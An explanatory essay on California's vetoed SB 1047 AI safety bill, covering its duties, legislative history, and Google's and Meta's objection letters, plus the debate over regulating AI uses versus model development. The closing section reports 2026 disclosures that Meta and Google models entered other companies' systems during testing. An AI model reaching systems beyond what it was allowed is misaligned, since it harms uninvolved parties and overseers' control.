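# Google's and Meta's objections to California's SB 1047

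## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. It addressed catastrophic harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that takes down part of the power grid. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Google and Meta, two California companies that train large models, opposed it in letters and public statements.

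Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, presented it as a set of safety standards for the makers of the most powerful systems, with no duties for startups that develop less potent ones. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. (A "sponsor" in Sacramento is an outside organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it.)

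Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, so any description of its requirements has to specify a date. Google's and Meta's letters addressed the draft of 20 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised that draft point by point in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), two days before it was printed. The final text, which went to the governor as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differs from that draft in several ways that matter to the companies' objections.

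### Covered models, developers and critical harms

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations to set its weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs. Both the June draft and the final text defined a covered model as one whose training used more than 10^26 of these operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer itself would reasonably assess that cost, excluding salaries, from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

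Earlier drafts had no cost threshold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the 20 March draft, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model reasonably expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. A cheap model could therefore have been covered if it performed well enough. By June the bill had dropped the benchmark clause and added the $100 million threshold. From 2027 state regulators could have changed the operations threshold, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from an inflation adjustment in the final text.

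A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Under the June draft, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. The final text added a cost threshold of $10 million. Fine-tuned copies that did not qualify as new covered models were covered model derivatives, as were unmodified copies and copies altered in other ways, such as by removing safeguards or connecting the model to new tools.

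The developer was whoever initially trained a covered model, or did enough fine-tuning to create a new one. A firm that only built a product on another company's model was not a developer and had none of the duties described below. Many of the original developer's duties covered derivatives of its model as well as the model itself.

Everything then turned on the idea of a critical harm. In the final text this meant any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

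- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
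- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The final text does not set a number for "mass casualties". It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excludes harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. The June list was close to the final one, but in the committee's summary, the item on cyberattacks did not mention precise instructions, and the item on autonomous conduct referred to serious or violent felonies.

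### Before training

A developer's duties would have started before the first training run. Under the March version of the bill, a developer that could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in advance could skip most of these duties, including the heavier safeguards, by making a "positive safety determination" and certifying it under penalty of perjury. Later drafts called this the limited duty exemption. The amendments of 20 June removed it, so every developer of a covered model would have had to meet all the duties.

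SB 1047 would have required the developer to protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, in proportion to the risk. The final text mentions "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled and well-resourced attackers who work over a long period through several routes at once. The obvious worry is theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's controls.

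The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives under the developer's control. In the committee's summary of the June draft, the limit to what the developer controls applies only to derivatives, while in the final text it also applies to the covered model. The committee's staff read even the June wording as covering only models that developers control, which would exclude a copy on someone else's computer. The final text adds that a developer must take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

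The largest item was the safety and security protocol, a written plan of tests and safeguards that the developer had to adopt and follow. Under the June draft, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. The final text replaced this standard with reasonable care and was more specific about the protocol's contents. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. It had to set out a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, and explain how the tests dealt with possible changes after training. It also had to describe the conditions that would lead the developer to order a full shutdown, and the procedure for amending the protocol.

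The bill made senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed the protocol, and the developer had to review it every year. The June draft required the developer to send a copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and to send any changes within ten business days. The final text dropped that office and instead required the developer to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety or legally confidential information, and to give the state Attorney General the unredacted version on request.

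### Before release

The next duties would have applied before a developer used the model or gave others access to it. The final text counted any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. A company that used a covered model only for its own internal business would therefore have had to meet these duties too.

The developer would first have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Under the final text, it would also have had to record the tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. It would then have had to put appropriate safeguards in place and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

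The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative, or using it commercially, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after the assessment. The committee's summary of the June draft refers to a risk that the model "can cause or enable" such harm, while the final text refers to a risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" that harm. The final text does not define an unreasonable risk or require an official to approve a release in advance. The developer would have decided whether to release the model, and would have had to defend that decision if the state later challenged it.

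The June draft would have required one outside check before a developer could use or release a covered model. From 1 January 2028, the developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division.

### After release

The final text replaced the certificate with a yearly independent audit, starting two years earlier, on 1 January 2026. The auditor would report on the developer's compliance and internal controls and list any failures. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report.

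Each year the developer would also have had to file a statement of compliance, which the final text required its chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first release or non-test use. Each statement had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, estimate the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if the developer followed it, and explain how the signing officer had checked compliance. The June draft had called for an annual certification to the Frontier Model Division, but the final text required developers to send the statement to the Attorney General.

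Safety incidents had a much shorter deadline: 72 hours from the moment the developer learned of one. The final text started the clock as well when the developer learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had happened. No one need have suffered harm. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- the model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
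- someone stole, leaked or maliciously used the weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

### Enforcement and the remaining provisions

The Attorney General would have enforced the act through civil lawsuits, with remedies including court orders, damages and penalties scaled to the cost of the model. In the June draft, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, would have supported enforcement by reviewing developers' certifications, advising on possible violations and accrediting auditors. The version the California Legislature passed removed the division and enlarged the board to nine members. The existing Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations on thresholds and audits, subject to the board's approval.

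SB 1047 would also have regulated operators of computing clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take between eleven and twelve days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, ask about the business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut the resources down. The June draft also required cluster operators, and developers that sold access to covered models, to publish uniform price schedules, but the final text did not.

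The final text's whistleblower provisions barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing, though the final text made this depend on the Legislature funding it in a budget.

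### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking site that reproduces the bill's official history with page references to the legislative journals.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five amended Senate drafts | |
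| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 5 June | First amended Assembly draft | |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves the bill with amendments | 8–0 |
| 20 June | Draft with those amendments, the text that the companies' letters addressed | |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves the bill with amendments | 9–1 |
| 3 July | Draft with those amendments | |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with amendments | 11–3 |
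| 19 and 22 August | Last two amended drafts | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The official count of the Assembly vote is 48 to 16, but other accounts give different figures. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), reported 41 to nine, and Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, announced 49 to 15. Both are probably earlier tallies of the same roll call. Forty-one is the bare majority in the 80-seat Assembly, so the newspaper may have used a figure from while members were still voting. One member switching from aye to no would explain the difference between the senator's figure and the official count, and the California State Assembly's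 *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 28 August records such changes on other bills that day. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, also gave the Senate's final vote as 29 to nine, one aye short of the official record.

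## What Google and Meta wrote, and where they differed

Google and Meta joined the argument over SB 1047 late, after the Senate had passed the bill. Alice Friend, for Google, and Rob Sherman, for Meta, wrote to California officials in June 2024. Until then, the two companies had mostly let trade associations speak, according to *Big Tech and the little guy*, an issue of POLITICO's newsletter on California politics (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). Kevin McKinley, who handled state policy for Meta, spoke to a newspaper about the bill in early August.

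The public record of both letters consists mainly of press quotations. Four news accounts together quote about ten passages from Meta's letter and one from Google's, so an argument known only from Meta's letter may also have been in Google's.

### The trade associations before June

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, was an early opponent. In a letter on 11 March, it told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Two weeks later the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote on behalf of a coalition to oppose the 20 March draft. The coalition said it shared the goal of safe AI development, but that the federal government was already dealing with the issue and a California law would add confusion to rules that were already fragmenting.

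In a May letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a coalition discussed the bill's text in more detail. It asked legislators not to require safety protocols until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, had finished its work. It also complained that the bill put almost all liability on developers and ignored the rest of the "AI value chain", meaning the other firms and people between a model and its final use. The coalition wrote that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, and that this would impede open-source release.

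By 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed nineteen organisations under "opposition", including TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and two more under "oppose unless amended". Neither Google nor Meta was on the list. Some of the listed organisations, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious connection with AI.

The committee quoted CalChamber twice while explaining its own amendments. In one passage CalChamber called the limited duty exemption a "perpetual catch-22", because developers had to claim it before they had a model to test. In the other it objected that developers of open-source models could not provide a full shutdown. The amendments of 20 June partly addressed both complaints before Meta wrote.

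Chamber of Progress instead emphasized competition. In a passage that the committee also quoted, it argued that the bill would entrench the biggest companies by giving special treatment to the largest existing models and to models built on them. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, added that developers risked up to four years in prison for perjury, and that the bill might violate the First Amendment by restraining the publication of code in advance. The page also wrongly claimed that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it had no hazardous capability. Even the earlier drafts required this only from developers who wanted the exemption.

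None of the quoted passages from Google's or Meta's letters mentions perjury or free speech, which is a good reason not to attribute the associations' arguments on those subjects to the companies. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, included both companies in a group of seven that either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to associations that did, but it warned that a member does not necessarily support everything its association says. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill on social media, but his posts were personal statements and do not necessarily reflect Meta's position.

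### Alice Friend's letter for Google

Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote in June to members of the Assembly and to the Newsom administration. According to Korte and Gardiner's summary of her letter, she argued that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks and harms.

That sentence makes two claims, one about the bill's drawbacks and one about its benefits. The word "known" may matter, because SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes that had not happened, involving models larger than any in public use. Some critics wanted legislators to work on existing problems such as privacy and misinformation instead, and Friend may have been making that argument. But the wording is the reporters' paraphrase, and it is too short to show which risks she had in mind.

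The one direct quotation, Google's claim that the bill would make "California one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", comes from The Markup's August article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The article does not give the letter's author or date. It is probably Friend's letter, since no other Google letter from before then has come up in the coverage.

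It is unclear which draft she addressed, because new versions of the bill appeared on 5 and 20 June, and Korte and Gardiner say only that she wrote "this month". If she wrote in the first half of June, she was criticising a text that still had the limited duty exemption and did not yet require outside audits. It is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that Google's letter addressed the 20 June draft.

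None of the accounts reports a specific amendment Google requested. This is the largest gap in the record, because Google's formal position, described below, depended on amendments.

### Rob Sherman's letter for Meta

Sherman, a Meta vice president and the company's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote a five-page letter dated or sent on Tuesday 25 June, five days after the amended draft appeared. Korte and Gardiner described it as the first time Meta had spoken out on state-level AI regulation.

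The accounts differ on who received Sherman's letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, which has most of the direct quotations, says Sherman wrote to Wiener. Korte and Gardiner say the letter went to Newsom's staff and key lawmakers. Both can be true if Sherman addressed the letter to Wiener and sent copies to the others.

Sherman began from agreement, or at least included some: Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely and responsibly. He nevertheless had "significant concerns", and he wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. One sentence of the letter, which Newsday printed in its report on the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote of 2 July, lists four objections in this order:

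1. The bill would make the AI ecosystem less safe.
2. It would endanger the open-source models that startups and small businesses rely on.
3. It would rely on standards that do not exist.
4. It would fragment regulation.

The first objection is the most surprising, since the bill's purpose was safety, and the quoted passages give no reasoning for it. They give none for the fourth either, although CalChamber's coalition had made the same complaint in March.

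The second objection, about open source, is much more detailed. By "open source" Meta meant what others call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. As Korte and Gardiner summarise the argument, the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they are not equipped to prevent. Developers would respond by keeping their models closed, and the market could shrink to a handful of models. Small companies would then lose the free models they build their products on. The Washington Examiner quotes Sherman's complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and his claim that the bill "discourages a key avenue" by which startups compete.

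Meta had an obvious stake in open source. It had gone further than its competitors in releasing its own language model, Llama, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times by August, according to The Markup. That stake explains why open source is so prominent in the letter, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

On the third objection, Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kinds of safety testing the bill contemplated, and that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks and testing frameworks to use. He said SB 1047 was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist". The May coalition letter had made the point more softly, asking legislators to wait for NIST.

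The quoted passages contain no proposed amendment, and Meta does not say in them whether it wanted a narrower bill, a delay until standards were ready, or no state bill at all.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered on the day of the letter. "It doesn’t cover startups. It doesn’t ban open sourcing," he said in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner. Both claims were correct, but neither addressed Sherman's argument, which was reportedly that the bill would hurt startups indirectly because the companies it covered would stop giving models away. To rebut that, Wiener would have had to show that the bill's liability was too limited to change what Meta released.

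Another part of his statement came closer to doing so. Korte and Gardiner report that he said the Attorney General would enforce the law only in limited and extreme circumstances. The June draft partly supported this. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the draft allowed court orders and damages only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

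Wiener also complained about misinformation, especially the "false and absurd" claim that developers would go to prison if a model they released caused harm. That claim came from critics around Y Combinator, a startup incubator that had organised its own letter against the bill. He ended by accusing some people in the technology sector of opposing all regulation of AI, however limited. He did not say that Meta was one of them, and Sherman's endorsement of the bill's goals is some evidence that it was not. But without any amendments to examine, it is hard to say what regulation Meta would have accepted.

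### Kevin McKinley's remarks in August

McKinley's remarks are the least formal of the three items. He made them in a meeting with members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board, in the second week of August or shortly before. The latest published draft of the bill at that time was from 3 July. The newspaper reported his remarks in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

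He first repeated Sherman's concession, saying that Meta was "aligned" with Wiener's goals and with the way Wiener described the bill. He then said Meta was concerned about the bill's effect on AI innovation, "particularly in California, and particularly on open source innovation". In the reported remarks, he did not mention missing standards or fragmented regulation. The conversation was short, so the omission may mean very little, but it suggests that Meta most wanted the newspaper to remember its objection about innovation.

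McKinley also said that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Redlining a bill means marking the changes one wants in its text. Anthropic, a San Francisco developer of large AI models, had done roughly this in a letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July. Among other changes, Anthropic wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and to drop pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action by the state before any harm has occurred. McKinley may have meant that no set of edits would satisfy Meta, or only that the work was difficult.

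### The formal positions

In June, the privacy committee's staff grouped organisations by their position on SB 1047 under four headings: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. Transformer reported that the next committee's analysis, for the Assembly Judiciary hearing on 2 July, listed Google as opposing unless amended, Meta as having "concerns", and IBM as fully opposed. Transformer's report is the only evidence here for these three positions.

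Such labels and letters matter more than they might seem to, because the hearing left little time for argument. The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position on the bill.

Google's formal position, "oppose unless amended", was stronger than Meta's, "concerns". Google opposed the bill but would withdraw its opposition if it got the changes it wanted, while Meta stopped short of asking legislators to vote no. Yet Meta's criticism got more press attention, and Newsday named both companies among the bill's fierce opponents. Staff may have labeled Meta's position "concerns" simply because Sherman had written of "significant concerns".

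The labels are also a poor guide to how willing each company was to negotiate. Google's position implied that it could accept some version of SB 1047. Meta's label was milder, but six weeks later its state policy manager doubted that anyone could easily fix the bill.

### The two letters compared

The comparison below uses only claims that reporters attributed to one company or the other. "Not reported" means that these reporters did not attribute the claim to Google. The Markup describes both companies' letters as lengthy, so Google's contained more than reporters described.

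| Claim | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would harm AI innovation in California | Very strong: among the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" | Strong: it would "deter AI innovation in California" |
| The bill would fail to improve safety | Moderate: it would not substantially address known risks | Very strong: it would make the AI ecosystem less safe |
| The required standards do not exist | Not reported | Categorical: "no existing benchmarks" |
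| Developers would be liable for what they cannot prevent | Not reported | Strong, and the basis of the open-source argument |
| The bill would discourage open-source release | Not reported | Strong: "unrealistic obligations" |
| Startups and small businesses would suffer | Not reported | Strong: it would "undermine their ability to compete" |
| The bill would fragment regulation | Not reported | Stated without detail |
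| The company shares the bill's aims | Not reported | Explicit, in June and again in August |

The two companies shared one claim, that SB 1047 would damage AI innovation in California, and Google stated it more strongly. Google ranked the state against the rest of the world, while Meta's Sherman predicted a deterrent effect without saying how large it would be. Neither quotation comes with a cost estimate or an example of a project the company would move or cancel.

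Friend and Sherman only partly agreed on safety. Friend reportedly said the bill would do little about known risks, while Sherman reportedly said it would increase danger. A legislator could accept Friend's claim and still vote for the bill as a precaution against future risks, but one who accepted Sherman's would have to vote against it. Sherman therefore needed stronger evidence than Friend did, and the reported passages contain none.

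Open source looks like the clearest difference, but the press coverage may exaggerate it. Google had also released its work openly. It published BERT, an influential language model, in 2018, and The Markup lists its TensorFlow software among the tools other developers build on. Google's letter could easily have discussed open source too. The record does support the conclusion that Meta made open source central, since Sherman and McKinley both stressed it.

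Some arguments in the coverage can't be attributed specifically to Google or Meta. Newsday reported that opponents as a group, with Meta and Google as examples, thought the law should target people who exploit AI systems for harm instead of the systems' developers. It also reported that opponents wanted to wait for federal guidance. Both arguments closely resemble those in the coalition letters. They may well have been in the companies' letters too, but Newsday's sentence covers venture capital firms and technology companies together, so it can't establish what Friend or Sherman wrote.

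A photo caption in the same report creates a similar problem by attributing to both Meta and Google the claim that the bill fundamentally misunderstands the industry. Korte and Gardiner quote nearly the same words only from Sherman's letter, so the caption writer probably applied Meta's phrase to Google too.

The Markup reported that the large technology companies had hardly discussed the whistleblower protections, a substantial part of the bill, even in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers. Google declined to comment on those provisions, and Meta declined to make McKinley available.

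Whistleblower protection was under public debate when Google and Meta sent their letters. Earlier in June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly called for better protection for AI whistleblowers. They argued that existing law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The privacy committee then recommended the broader protections, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that restrictive non-disclosure agreements had left industry insiders feeling muzzled. Google and Meta argued to legislators against the duties on developers but did not contest the protections for developers' employees. They may have had no objection to these protections, or may have seen little to gain from opposing them in public.

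## Regulating uses of AI instead of the development of models

SB 1047 put its duties on the company that trained a model, while many opponents wanted the law to target people who use models to do harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* treats this as a genuine disagreement about regulation, separate from the false claims about the bill. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* compares the dispute with a choice Congress made in the 1990s, when Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users posted.

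### The case for regulating uses

The argument starts from how general these models are. One model can summarise a patient's notes, fix a student's code and translate a contract, and its developer will never hear of most of the products that other firms build on it. In *Keep Open Source Free*, Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain and the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes the technology, a foundation model that others adapt to many purposes, from its applications, such as a chat website or a medical device that runs on the model. Regulators can write sensible rules for the medical device because they know who will use it and what could go wrong.

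A developer finishes a model before most of its applications exist, so it has to guess how the model will be used. Chamber of Progress objected that SB 1047 covered harm by any user of any app built on a model, which would force developers to imagine every bad outcome. Ng similarly argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that no AI builder could practically ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage.

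Testing may not help much either, because harm often depends on facts outside the model. A creditor and a fraudster could both ask for a firm email about an unpaid invoice, in the same words, and get the same reply. No test of the model would tell them apart. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited an essay on this theme, "AI safety is not a model property" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in its March letter about the bill (EFF (2024)).

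A fraudster who uses a model knows things about that use that the developer can't, and chose to cause the harm, which makes the fraudster the natural target for a penalty. Eight organisations gave this as their main reason for requesting a veto in an August letter to the governor, published by the trade association NetChoice (2024). They wrote that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and that laws could hold bad actors directly responsible. Another coalition's September veto request, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), also supported holding bad actors accountable for their own acts.

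A law regulating uses of AI could still be strict. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, suggested that legislators discuss autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scams that clone a relative's voice. Governments can also act on the physical steps between a model's answer and a weapon. In a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats pointed to existing controls on physical threats.

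Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* compares regulating AI models to a hypothetical attempt in 1984 to regulate chipmakers because of what terrorists might one day do with computer chips. The article argues that such rules would have been a poor answer, since almost everything people later did with computers, good and bad, needed chips. It concludes that Wiener should have regulated AI systems, the finished products that contain models, instead of the models themselves.

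### How much of this Google and Meta wrote

There is little evidence that Google or Meta made this argument. The Associated Press report in Newsday attributed it to venture capital firms and technology companies as a group, and neither Google nor Meta signed the NetChoice letter.

In the reported parts of her letter for Google, Alice Friend does not distinguish between regulating the development of AI and regulating its use. Her claim that the bill would do little about known risks is consistent with the argument for regulating uses, but equally consistent with several others. For example, someone could believe that legislators had picked the wrong risks and still want them to regulate developers.

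Rob Sherman's letter for Meta comes closer to this argument, since he complains about liability for scenarios that developers are not equipped to prevent. The Markup also reported Meta's argument that developers would fear being held responsible for every way others used their code. Both are premises of the case for regulating uses, but reporters did not attribute to Meta alone any statement that the law should apply to users instead.

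Sherman remarked that industry and governments were still working out how to test models, but there would be little reason to agree on such tests if only uses mattered. Sherman seems to have thought that testing models was worthwhile but that no one was ready to make it a legal duty.

Meta appears to have made part of the argument for regulating uses of AI instead of the development of models. Google may also have made it, in a letter that the press hardly quoted.

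### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, speaking for himself and not for Meta, was much more direct. He had held the view for years. Discussing the European Union's proposed AI rules in 2021, he told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021)).

In October 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He also accused people who wanted such rules of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to protect established companies from competitors.

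His comments on SB 1047 itself were mostly about its consequences. In June 2024 he asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). On 12 July he praised an "excellent argument" by Ng against the bill, in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). The post linked to the argument without summarising it. The linked piece may have been *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, where Ng called it a fundamental mistake to regulate AI technology instead of applications.

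LeCun's record suggests that he didn't invent the argument to defeat this bill. He objected in principle to regulating research and development, whereas Sherman's reported complaint in Meta's letter was about duties that developers could not yet meet.

### Duties before any use existed

SB 1047 required developers to have security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety and security protocol in place before training began, when there was no model for anyone to use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this part of the June draft as a requirement to create "good governance programs" before training.

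A second group of duties, including the assessment of the finished model, applied before release. For these, the developer did have to consider how other people might use the model, but without knowing who those people would be.

Wiener told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the bill only asked the large AI companies to do what they had repeatedly promised, which was to test their models before training and releasing them.

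Legislators considered another AI measure on 2 July, the day the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved SB 1047. Newsday reported that it dealt with discrimination by companies that use AI to screen job and rental applications. A bill like that applies to decisions about individuals, so the cost of training the model is irrelevant, and the employer or landlord is an obvious party to regulate.

To make SB 1047 a law regulating uses of AI, legislators would have had to discard its main parts. The thresholds for computing power and cost would have made no sense, since someone can do harm with a small model. Legislators would have had to impose duties on the businesses and individuals using models instead of on developers, and replace the single protocol for each model with separate rules for hospitals, power companies, laboratories and so on. The public computing cluster and perhaps the whistleblower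 protections could have survived, but the dispute was not about them.

Opponents who wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of the development of models needed a different bill, because no amendment to SB 1047 would have met their objection. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition recognized this in its *Floor Alert* (2024), an August appeal to Assembly members, writing that no amount of "fine-tuning or clarification" could repair a bill "broken at its core". The same problem could also explain why Kevin McKinley said SB 1047 was hard to redline, although he did not give a reason.

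### Replies to the argument

Supporters of the bill could accept that a general model has countless uses, because SB 1047 focused on a short list of catastrophes. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without predicting all its other uses. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by the senator's office, described developers' duty as a safety evaluation for "foreseeable risks".

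The bill did not require perfect foresight about those risks either. The NetChoice coalition quoted eight members of Congress who said it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do". That would be unreasonable, but the bill did not require it. Lovely points out that even the stricter standard in earlier drafts, reasonable assurance, did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents could still object that nobody knew how much certainty a court would require.

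Punishing misuse also works badly against the people SB 1047 was most meant to guard against. A fine or prison sentence may deter a fraudster, but it is much less likely to deter a terrorist who expects to die or a foreign military unit beyond the reach of Californian courts. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a capable general model can quickly be put to any use, and that hostile states and terrorists will ignore a rule against a particular use. A reader made the same point in a comment on Understanding AI, imagining that North Korea had fine-tuned a future version of Meta's Llama to attack infrastructure. The reader also answered the comparison with chips, arguing that if AI turned out to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the control of fissile material would be the better precedent.

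This reply is strong but less conclusive than it seems, because a determined attacker who can't use a Californian company's model may find one from a developer that does no business in the state. SB 1047 would then have delayed the attacker or left them with a weaker model. Whether that justifies the bill's duties depends on how much more capable the covered models are than the alternatives, which can't be determined from either side's general principle.

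Another consideration is who can take precautions most easily. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, and every product built on the model starts with that safeguard. If the law relied on users instead, thousands of businesses would have to add their own safeguards, and malicious users would add none. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, proposed in its August letter on the bill that responsibility should reflect each party's ability to cause or mitigate harm.

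Mozilla's principle can favour either developers or users, depending on the case. The developer is usually better placed to remove a dangerous ability from a model, while a hospital is better placed to check whether a diagnostic tool works on its patients. A safeguard is also useful only while it stays in place, which is harder to ensure once outsiders can alter a model's weights.

Wiener also answered that California could regulate both the uses of AI and the development of models. He told Goldman that separate bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and revenge porn, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". Ng had told her that he would love to see a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography, so he and Wiener wanted similar things on this point but disagreed about whether such laws were enough.

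Rules on the use of AI are not enough to prevent theft of a model or accidents during training or testing. A thief who steals the weights may be anywhere in the world, and only the developer could have secured them. A model that acts on its own in a laboratory may have no outside user. California's 2025 bill on the same subject, SB 53, addressed this by including a model's development and storage, as well as its use, in its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

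### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2024, harm to outsiders from an unreleased model was mostly hypothetical. The NetChoice coalition called the harms SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical", and Platformer, which was sympathetic to critics who thought the bill premature, wrote that existing models had shown no risk of catastrophic harm.

Two years after Google and Meta sent their letters, CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September 2026 reported on disclosures that a Meta model and one of Google's Gemini models had entered other companies' systems during testing.

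The disclosures are good evidence for one of the replies above, because testing is part of development and in these cases it affected companies that had not agreed to take part. A law that applied only to customers who misuse a released model would not have covered anyone in these cases, and it would have applied too late.

Developers who test a model's hacking ability normally tell it to break into something. If the model reaches a real company's system instead of a practice target, the main fault may lie in how people set up the test. That would still be a failure in development, but a more ordinary one than a model forming its own plan, and weaker evidence that models are dangerous in themselves.

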